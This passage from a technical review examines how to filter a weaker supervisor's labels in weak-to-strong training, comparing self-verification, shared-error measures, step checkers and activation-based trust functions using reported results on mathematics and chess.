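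Using P(IK) for mathematics would therefore probably require problems with known answers. If enough of those problems contained "twice", the student could learn that it tends to get them wrong. Self-consistency cannot detect these errors if the student always gives the same answer. The smoothing step would be harder to transfer, because two worked solutions have no meaningful average and similar-looking problems often have different answers.

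### Checking a finished solution

A student that checks solutions makes two kinds of mistake, and their effect on purity depends on the supervisor. Suppose a share p of the weak solutions are right, and the student accepts a share t of the right ones and a share f of the wrong ones. Then

purity = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If the supervisor is right 25% of the time and the student accepts 90% of the right solutions and 30% of the wrong ones, only half of the kept solutions are right. If the student accepts 10% of the wrong ones instead, 75% of the kept solutions are right. With a poor supervisor, a good filter must therefore accept very few of the wrong solutions.

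Early research suggested that models were bad at this. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2023. Huang and colleagues found that models may not reliably improve their answers without dependable outside feedback. Tyen and colleagues found that models often failed to locate errors in reasoning but could correct the errors once told where they were.

Newer models judge whole solutions much better. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on whole solutions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so guessing scores 50%. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured between 76.6% and 87.7% for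 six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on human-graded olympiad proofs.

Models are still unreliable at checking research-level mathematics. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna grade proofs in number theory as correct, partial or seriously flawed. The models agreed with the experts 66.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for always giving the most common grade. In 7.1% of verdicts, a model accepted a proof that the experts had not. A procedure with separate summaries of the proof and any supporting code reduced this to 4.9%, but the models then rejected more correct proofs and agreed with the experts slightly less often.

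These figures come from some of the best available judges. The students in most weak-to-strong experiments are older or have had little training beyond pretraining, and would probably do worse. On the olympiad solutions, Llama 3.3 70B had a balanced accuracy of 57.0% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 55.7%. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker models mark nearly every step as correct. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same habit in self-verification. Before further training, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 93% of its own right answers, but also many wrong ones.

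Naik and colleagues describe two ways a model overlooks an error in a proof. It may repeat the faulty argument and approve it, or it may fill in a missing argument itself and then treat the proof as complete. The second could be a particular problem for a strong student, which can often repair what a weak supervisor wrote. One of their prompts uses this tendency to find errors by asking the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial.

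The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Asking for strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, because the model rejected many correct proofs. The most reliable procedure combined 12 verdicts from eight prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight verdicts were favourable. On one set of proofs, it raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 75.5% to 85.2%. But the researchers chose the prompts and the threshold using several hundred graded proofs, which may not be available in a weak-to-strong setting.

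### Making the student a better judge

Learning to solve problems does not reliably teach a model to check solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions. They then measured how accurately each version judged another model's solutions.

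| Student | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The students trained to judge also became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. The 7B student averaged 38.4% on six benchmarks after learning to judge and 38.9% after learning to solve. The version trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens.

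This training rewarded the student when its verdict matched a reference answer. In a weak-to-strong setting, the supervisor's answers would have to replace the reference answers, and the student would learn to approve any systematic error in them. The student might need to learn to judge from a small set of clean labels before it could filter the weak ones.

Another approach gives the student a different way to check its solutions. Zou and colleagues' system first tests the final answer against the conditions in the question, then checks the reasoning from the beginning. On the roommates problem, the first test checks whether 15 is five more than twice 10, which it is not. Both tests can use software for exact calculation. The system revises the solution and repeats the tests until a version passes both or it reaches a limit on attempts.

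On 170 competition problems, its final answers were on average 13.5 percentage points more accurate than those of the best earlier method in the comparison. The experiment measured corrected answers, not how much of a filtered training set was correct. Checking an answer by substitution would also miss the error if the student overlooked the word "twice" in the conditions.

### When both models make the same mistake

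A student that shares the supervisor's mistakes will tend to approve them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 open models on nine benchmarks, including GSM8K and AIME. They measure how much a judge helps by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right

Among the 21 models with training beyond pretraining, filtering increased purity least when a model judged its own solutions, more when it judged other models in its family, and most when it judged models from other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Across pairs of different models, judges also accepted more wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more alike.

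Self-verification may have added so little for newer models partly because they already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Many weak-to-strong experiments use a supervisor and a student from the same family, such as Llama2-7b and Llama2-70b. If the results from Lu and colleagues carry over, the student would be better at judging a supervisor from another family. Mathematics is a favourable subject for judging, which brought larger gains there than on questions that mainly require factual knowledge. A difference in ability may also help. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge solutions by all three models, and each found errors most easily in those by Claude, the weakest solver.

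Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity by the mistakes that two models share. A raw agreement rate would be misleading, since two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For questions with k options, it is

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

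CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. Observed agreement is the probability that the models choose the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. With two options and a₁ = a₂ = 0.7, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If the observed agreement is 0.79, CAPA is 0.5. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. Calculating a₁ and a₂ requires knowing some of the correct answers.

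When nine models judged free-text answers, they gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

In the weak-to-strong experiment, four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters each labelled data for three students with 7 to 9 billion. The researchers tested the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks from the study by Burns and colleagues. They measured each pair's CAPA before training, then trained the student with the loss that lets it disagree with its supervisor. The correlation between CAPA and the student's improvement was −0.85, so students gained more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own.

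Most of this relationship may reflect accuracy rather than similarity. After adjusting for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation was −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. The study did not vary similarity alone, so it cannot establish that similarity caused the smaller gains. The students trained on all the weak labels, and the tasks had a fixed set of answers, so the result does not test a filter on worked solutions.

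The average scores suggest that a student can also learn facts from a weaker model. The students improved from 75.1% to 82.5% when trained on the supervisor's answers, and to 86.3% when trained on correct answers. On questions that the supervisor got right and the strong ceiling model got wrong, the supervisor's students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge gained from the supervisor, though some of it could be ordinary variation between two training runs. A student that ignored the supervisor whenever they disagreed would lose this benefit.

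A comparison of 130 models found that more accurate models also make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a student may become less able to detect its supervisor's errors as both improve. Comparing the two models' outputs would not reveal an error they share, as with the supervisors Li and Cai studied.

### Judging individual steps

A student that accepts whole solutions because their final answers look right will keep some faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models on 32 questions chosen because a baseline model had reached the right answer only through wrong reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them through wrong reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them through wrong reasoning. These rates of wrong reasoning would be lower on ordinary questions.

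Locating the first error is harder than judging a whole solution. On the olympiad solutions, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 70.6% when asked directly for the first wrong step, 19 points below its score on whole solutions. Having it judge every step and taking the first one it rejected raised the figure to 76.7%. More reasoning before the verdict also helped, but a majority vote among several quick verdicts did not help one open model.

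*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) selects which noisy step labels to use for training a process reward model, a separate model that scores reasoning steps. The questions are about biology, such as whether reducing one gene's activity changes another's in a certain type of cell. Qwen3-4B wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning, and six automatic labellers marked each step as right or wrong. Three labellers used a larger Qwen model, each with different background material in the prompt. The other three had smaller models continue the reasoning from that step several times, and marked the step by how often the continuations reached the true answer. The majority verdict became the step's label.

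Two signals then estimate how reliable each label is:

- Self-consensus is 1 minus the variance of the six verdicts, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. It is 1 if all six agree and 0.75 if they split evenly.
- Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 steps most similar in meaning. In one version, these must also concern similar genes.

The steps are divided into four groups according to whether each of the two signals is high or low. To build a smaller training set, the method repeatedly finds the group furthest below a quarter of the total and adds the chain of reasoning with the most steps from that group. The set therefore deliberately includes steps with unreliable labels. A separate technique keeps the chains whole but ignores the labels of some groups when calculating the loss.

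The researchers tested the step checker by having it choose the best of eight solutions. The first two rows of the table give F1 on a cell type absent from the checker's training. F1 combines precision with the share of positive cases found. The last row gives accuracy on a different task about genetic variants.

| Solutions and test | One solution | Majority vote | Checker trained on all 351,000 chains | Checker trained on 100,000 selected chains |
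|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, new cell type | 53.2 | 55.6 | 64.0 | about 64.5 |
| rbio1 (a biology model), new cell type | 56.6 | 54.6 | 70.6 | 68.4–69.7 |
| Genetic variants | 80.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 84.1–84.5% |

Selection greatly reduced the amount of training data, but it did not consistently produce a better checker. The full set did better on rbio1's solutions. The selected sets did better on genetic variants, but by only two or three answers if the test had 290 questions, as the percentages suggest.

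Ignoring labels had a similar effect. A checker trained only on steps with high values on both signals used about 62% of the labels and scored about 64, almost the same as a checker trained on all the labels. Adding steps on which the labellers disagreed but whose neighbours had clear verdicts improved results on the new cell type, though those steps were much less useful alone.

The experiment differs from real weak-to-strong training in two ways. All six labellers used the true final answer, and the four-billion-parameter step checker was much smaller than the 32-billion-parameter model behind three of the labellers.

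A wrong step would also look reliable under both consensus signals if every labeller approved it. Chan and colleagues had no expert labels for the steps, so they could not measure how often this happened. Such labels are slow to produce. The 1,860 in *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours of work, or about 16 minutes per step.

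## Scoring weak answers with a predictor trained on other labelled data

A filter based on agreement or confidence lets through any mistake that all the models involved make consistently. Correct answers would expose such mistakes, but nobody has them for the questions the supervisor labels. Researchers often do have them for other questions of the same kind. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use those answers to train a small neural network, which they call a trust function, to predict whether a weak supervisor's answer is right. Their study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also compares this filter with several simpler ones.

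### How a trust function scores an answer

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. The trust function takes the last layer's activations at the last token of the supervisor's output, when the supervisor has processed the question and its whole reply. It turns them into a trust score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the answer is right.

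1. The supervisor answers questions from a labelled dataset, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The trust function learns to predict these marks from the activations.
3. The supervisor answers questions from an unlabelled dataset in the same format, and the trust function scores the answers.
4. The student trains on the answers with the highest scores.

In the main mathematics experiment, the labelled questions came from MATH and the unlabelled ones from OMNI-MATH, a harder collection. Scoring takes very little compute because the supervisor already produces the activations as it writes its answers.

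A trust function could learn to recognise a systematic error such as ignoring the word "twice", as could P(IK), the student's estimate of whether it knows an answer. This would require labelled questions with enough examples of the error, and activations that reflect it.

The usual measure of such a predictor is AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. On chess puzzles, AUC rose from 0.76 with 100 labelled examples to 0.96 with 50,000. The predictor still reached 0.74 using activations from the end of the question, before the supervisor had written a move. Much of the score may therefore reflect how hard the question is for the supervisor.

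Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a similar network to rank several solutions to the same question, where the question's difficulty is no help. For solutions by a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, its AUC within questions was about 0.72 on GSM8K and 0.60 on MATH-500. A network of similar size that received only the text reached 0.52 on GSM8K. Activations therefore contain information about the solution itself, but the signal is weak on harder problems.

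### Filters compared at equal size

Uzunoğlu and colleagues had every filter keep the same number of answers, so differences between students reflect which answers each filter chose. The simplest alternatives to the trained predictor score an answer by the average log-probability the supervisor gave it, or by the confidence the supervisor reports when prompted. Another keeps questions on which two weak supervisors agree, without using the student. Others use reward models to score the text of an answer. For the comparison with true labels, the student trained on as many correct answers as each filter kept.

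The table shows average accuracy in percent, calculated from the paper's results. General knowledge covers five multiple-choice tests and eight students, chess covers eight students, AIME covers four supervisor-student pairs, and MATH-500 covers one student.

| Selection | General knowledge | Chess | AIME | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.6 | 0 | 16.9 | 45.8 |
| Random | 71.8 | 30.2 | 24.9 | 43.0 |
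| Token probability | 71.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 41.3 |
| Token probability, five examples in prompt | 73.4 | – | – | – |
| Stated confidence | – | 29.2 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Two supervisors agree | 72.0 | – | – | – |
| Reward model | 71.2 | – | – | – |
| Trust score | 74.2 | 34.8 | 26.0 | 51.1 |
| True labels | 74.3 | 37.0 | 26.9 | 51.7 |

The trust score was the best filter in every column. Stated confidence did slightly worse than random selection on chess and AIME, and agreement between two supervisors barely helped on general knowledge. Agreement is a weaker signal there than in Yang and colleagues' experiments because two wrong answers to a multiple-choice question often match.

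The general-knowledge result probably overstates how well the trust function works. The function was trained on about 100,000 training questions distributed with the MMLU benchmark, which were taken from older datasets, including ARC and OpenBookQA. Three of the five tests also come from those two datasets. On the training questions for these three tests, which the filter selected from, the function's AUC was between 0.996 and 1.000, so it had probably already seen many of them with their answers.

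On the other two tests, AUC with the Qwen supervisor was 0.85 for SciQ and 0.76 for SocialIQA (questions about social situations). Students trained on answers with high trust scores averaged 1.1 points more on SciQ and 1.5 more on SocialIQA than students trained on random answers, and came within 0.2 points of students trained on true labels. But token probability with five examples in the prompt did almost as well, with differences of 0.4 points on SciQ and less than 0.1 on SocialIQA.

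The comparison doesn't include a student trained on every weak answer, which would show whether discarding most of the data hurts performance. It also doesn't include a student trained on the labelled data used to train the trust function. A researcher with thousands of labelled MATH problems could use them to train the student for AIME without any weak supervisor.

### Recovery is a different measure from PGR

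The paper summarises its results with a measure called recovery:

recovery = (student score − untrained score) / (score with true labels − untrained score)

PGR has the same form as recovery but subtracts the supervisor's score instead of the untrained student's, and the two measures can differ widely. On chess, every untrained student scored 0. With a supervisor at 28.5%, a seven-billion-parameter OLMo2 student reached 41.2% with the trust score and 52.9% with true labels, which gives a recovery of 78% but a PGR of 52%. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a recovery of 54% and a PGR of 0%.

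On AIME, recovery is a stricter measure than PGR because the student started ahead of its supervisor. Before training, the eight-billion-parameter student solved 18.9% of the problems, while the 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor solved only 4.3%. With the student's score after training on true labels as the ceiling, the untrained student already had a PGR of about 63% but a recovery of 0%.

### Little room for filtering on AIME

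For AIME, the students trained with GRPO on the supervisor's final answers. All the models were from the Qwen3 family.

| Supervisor | Student | Untrained | Random | Trust score | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| 1.7B | 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| 4B | 8B | 18.9% | 27.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| 8B | 8B | 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% | 28.4% |

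The paper reports recovery of between 89% and 93% for the trust score, but random selection already recovered 84% in the second row. For the 8B student, a perfect filter could have added only about 1.5 points to random selection, and the trust score added 0.6 or 0.7. The 4B student had 3.3 points to gain, and the trust score added 2.4 of them.

Part of the reason is that Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated the supervisor's true accuracy at each difficulty level and drew more of the random baseline's questions from the levels where it did well. The baseline therefore contained more right answers than a plain random sample. The supervisor's errors may also have done little damage if the stronger student rarely produced the same wrong answers, since such labels are inactive in reinforcement learning.

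The paper calls a result "near-lossless" if a statistical test finds no significant difference from true labels. Two of the four AIME results qualify, but true labels gave higher scores in all four. The paper does not report a test comparing the trust score with random selection.

A text-based mathematics reward model with 72 billion parameters filtered about as well as the trust function. When it filtered the 1.7B supervisor's answers, the 4B student reached 23.3%, higher than with either the trust score or true labels. When it filtered the 4B supervisor's answers, the 8B student reached 27.5%, slightly below the 27.9% it reached with the trust score. The trust function's main advantage is therefore that it is smaller, at least when a suitable reward model exists.

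### Purity depends on how much the filter keeps

The trust function selected training sets that were 95% correct on MATH and 69% correct on OMNI-MATH, although its AUC was nearly the same on both (0.84 and 0.83). The difference comes largely from the questions and the number of answers kept. On MATH, the researchers kept 500 of about 7,500 answers from Gemma 3 1B, a supervisor that solved 44% of the test problems. If it did about as well on the training problems, more than 3,000 of its answers were right, and the filter needed to find only 500 of them.

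On OMNI-MATH, the filter kept 416 of 2,749 answers from the 1.7B Qwen3 model. Questions from the two easiest of the five difficulty levels accounted for a quarter of the pool but 83% of the kept answers.

The trust function removed most questions from the two hardest levels, which made up two thirds of the pool. It kept only 51 answers from those levels, and about 10 of them were right. Purity was therefore about 20% on hard questions, compared with 69% overall.

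### Two experiments with more room

Reinforcement learning can improve Qwen models on mathematics even when the rewards are wrong, so the AIME gains might have little to do with label quality. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the student and Gemma 3 1B as the supervisor. They trained the trust function on GSM8K, used it to choose 500 answers from the MATH training set, and tested the student on MATH-500.

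The choice of labels mattered much more here. Random selection lowered the student's score from 45.8% before training to 43.0%, and selecting by token probability or stated confidence also lowered it. Selecting by trust score raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from true labels. The paper reports the trust score's recovery as 92.2%, but its own formula gives 89%.

This result is the study's best evidence that the filter works on mathematics, but it covers only one pair of models, and the supervisor, at 43.5%, was almost as accurate as the untrained student. The result makes it unlikely that the method depends on a peculiarity of Qwen models. It does not show how much of the AIME gain came from correct labels, since random selection raised the Qwen students' scores by 7 to 9 points.

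*When Self-Belief Misleads* reports a similarly large benefit for a model that learns from its own majority answers. A small network uses activations, solution lengths and the split of votes to predict which of these answers are right. During training, the researchers keep the answers the network rates most reliable, obtain true labels for 20% of the questions, and drop the rest. The table shows averages over six mathematics tests.

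| Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| All the model's own | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true, chosen at random, the rest its own | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Learned selection, with 20% true labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

True labels for a random fifth of the questions hardly helped while the model kept training on its wrong majority answers. Learned selection gained 7.1 points over the model's own labels at the largest size. That gain comes from both choosing good questions to label and removing unreliable answers. Filtering probably had more room to help here because a model's own mistakes are active labels, while a weaker supervisor's mistakes often are not.

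### Why filtered labels can beat true ones on chess

On chess puzzles, students trained on filtered weak labels sometimes outperformed students trained on true labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues investigated why. They used puzzles from the website Lichess because each has a difficulty rating and a chess engine can evaluate the moves. The supervisor had trained briefly on 10,000 labelled puzzles, and each student trained on 50,000 puzzles. The trust function had also trained on Lichess puzzles, so this is an easier test than transfer to another dataset.

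The trust function favoured easier puzzles, so the researchers drew a control set of random puzzles with the same distribution of ratings. In another test, they kept the puzzles chosen by the trust function but replaced the supervisor's moves with the true ones, which changed 4.7% of the labels. The supervisor in the table is Qwen3-0.6B, which solved 6.9% of the test puzzles.

| Training puzzles and labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
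|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, weak labels | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random with matched difficulty, weak labels | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Chosen by trust score, weak labels | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Chosen by trust score, true labels | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Ordinary true-label training | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

Easier puzzles account for most of the benefit for the smallest student and about a third of it for the 4B student. The two larger students did worse with easier puzzles than with random ones, so their gains must have come from something else, most plausibly the more accurate labels.

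All four students scored slightly lower when the remaining errors were corrected and they trained on true labels for the same puzzles. One reason is that Lichess marks a single move as best, although other moves may be just as good. Of the kept moves counted as errors, 66% led to checkmate, and the engine often preferred the supervisor's move to the official one. Keeping such errors should help less in mathematics, where most problems have one correct final answer.

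The choice of puzzles also mattered when all the labels were true. The 14B student scored 43.6% when trained on the puzzles chosen by the trust function and 39.9% when trained on the ordinary set. The 4B and 8B students scored about a point higher with the ordinary set. A student trained on filtered labels may therefore outscore one trained on true labels because the filter chose more useful questions, even if its labels are no better.

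The kept puzzles also produced more consistent gradients, meaning different examples changed the student in more similar directions. The researchers suggest this makes training more stable. But the consistency may only reflect a less varied training set, which is not always an advantage.

With OLMo2-1B as supervisor, 93% of the labels the filter kept were correct, but the larger OLMo2 students still scored lower than when trained on true labels. The 7B student scored 41.2% instead of 52.9%, and the 13B student scored 41.5% instead of 54.5%. The 7% of kept labels that were wrong seem too few to explain gaps this large. If the filter kept mostly easy puzzles for this supervisor as well, the students may have lacked practice on hard ones.

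### Using each student as the next supervisor

A student that outperforms its supervisor can label data for a still larger student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built such a chain for chess, from the 0.6B model to the 14B model, and filtered the labels at each stage.

| How the 14B student trained | Score |
|---|---|
| Directly on the 0.6B model's labels, random selection | 38.1% |
| At the end of a chain, random selection | 39.1% |
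| On true labels | 40.0% |
| Directly on the 0.6B model's labels, trust score | 44.1% |
| Directly on the 8B model's labels, trust score | 46.1% |
| At the end of a chain, trust score | 48.2% |

The chain beat direct training from the smallest supervisor by 4.1 points when the labels were filtered, but by only 1 point when they were not. Filtering seems to matter more in a chain because each student's errors become the next student's labels. About half of the filtered chain's advantage disappears if a researcher can start with the 8B model as supervisor.

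The chain used true labels as well as weak ones. Each new supervisor has different activations, so it needs its own trust function, and the researchers chose chess because it offered enough labelled puzzles to train these functions. Shi and colleagues tried repeated rounds without such an outside check and saw diminishing returns. A chain for mathematics would need true answers to problems of the right difficulty at every stage.

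### Choosing a threshold with a known error rate

The experiments fixed the number of answers to keep by using the true answers to count how many the supervisor had got right, or, for chess, by choosing a round number. In practice, a researcher would have to set a threshold. Shi and colleagues left this problem open for self-consistency, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a rule that uses a small calibration set, a sample of the target questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, the rule calculates

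upper bound on noise = observed noise + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Observed noise is the share of wrong answers among the n calibration answers that pass the threshold, and δ is the accepted risk that the true noise exceeds the bound. The rule picks the lowest threshold whose bound does not exceed the target.

Suppose 500 calibration answers pass and the researcher wants 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05. The margin is √(ln 20 / 1,000), or about 5.5 percentage points. The rule can then guarantee at most 10% noise only if the observed noise is at most 4.5%, which allows 22 wrong answers out of 500. With only 100 passing answers, the margin is 12.2 points, so the rule could not guarantee 10% noise even if all of them were right.

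The chess test of the rule used 3,000 labelled puzzles, a 10% noise target and 90% confidence. The chosen threshold, a trust score of 0.895, kept 16.1% of a separate pool, and less than 10% of the kept labels were wrong.

However, the formal guarantee does not cover this procedure. The formula is valid for a threshold fixed in advance, but the rule tries up to 3,000 thresholds and picks one that passes, which favours lucky results. After a standard correction for this, the best bound was 15.1%, so no threshold met the target. The paper suggests choosing the threshold on one half of the calibration set and checking it on the other. About 240 puzzles would then pass in the second half, giving a margin of 7 percentage points, so the observed noise could be at most 3%.

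A 10% noise target would be harder to meet in mathematics. Only about 80% of the OMNI-MATH answers that the trust function kept were right, even at the easiest level, so filtering to that target might leave very little data. The bound also covers only the average error rate, so a training set could meet the target even if most of its answers to one kind of hard question were wrong.

### Where the score stops working

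The trust function's labelled data must resemble the task. A trust function trained on chess had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing. Transfer within mathematics works better, with an AUC of 0.83 from MATH to OMNI-MATH. Li and Zhu also found that networks trained on GSM8K or MATH-500 chose solutions to olympiad problems nearly as well as a seven-billion-parameter reward model.

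Transfer into mathematics from other subjects looks less promising. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes a simple predictor that uses only the activations from the question. After training on trivia, it transferred to other datasets better than competing methods did, except on GSM8K. The P(IK) score of Lang, Huang and Li also failed to transfer from school science to GSM8K.

A trust function also cannot filter labels written by people, whom the weak supervisor is meant to stand in for, because people provide no activations. A filter could use the strong student's activations instead. The AI agents in the study by Wen and colleagues devised one such method, Overlap Density, for judging which of two chat responses people prefer. It favours weak labels that the strong model's activations predict well and that match the labels of similar examples, then trains on the best half. It reached a PGR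 of 0.75 without a labelled dataset, although the agents could check their ideas against the true labels as often as they liked.

It is unclear whether this kind of selection would help with mathematics or code. The researchers tried two of the agents' methods outside chat, but only for judging finished solutions and programs. According to Anthropic, the best method overall did well on mathematics but had a PGR of only 0.47 on code. The other method, which relied heavily on the strong model's own predictions, had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

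Trust functions predict only whether the final answer is right, so they can accept a solution with faulty steps. This mattered little in the mathematics experiments, where the students trained only on final answers, but it would matter if a student trained on the supervisor's written solutions.

Activations may not reveal faulty steps very well either. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on the activations of two Qwen3 models working on hard mathematics problems. For final answers, the predictors had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as the number of sentences. Much of what activations reveal about a solution may therefore also be visible in its text.

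Subhnil and colleagues also had the models continue their solutions from many points to find when a correct answer became practically out of reach. In some wrong solutions, a single step ruined an attempt that could still have succeeded. The predictor for the larger model gave 81% of these solutions at least an even chance of being right, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions that remained recoverable throughout. A predictor with a different training design reversed this ordering, so the pattern is not a fixed property of the activations. No single predictor they tested located the ruinous step better than a rule that guessed its position from the length of the solution.
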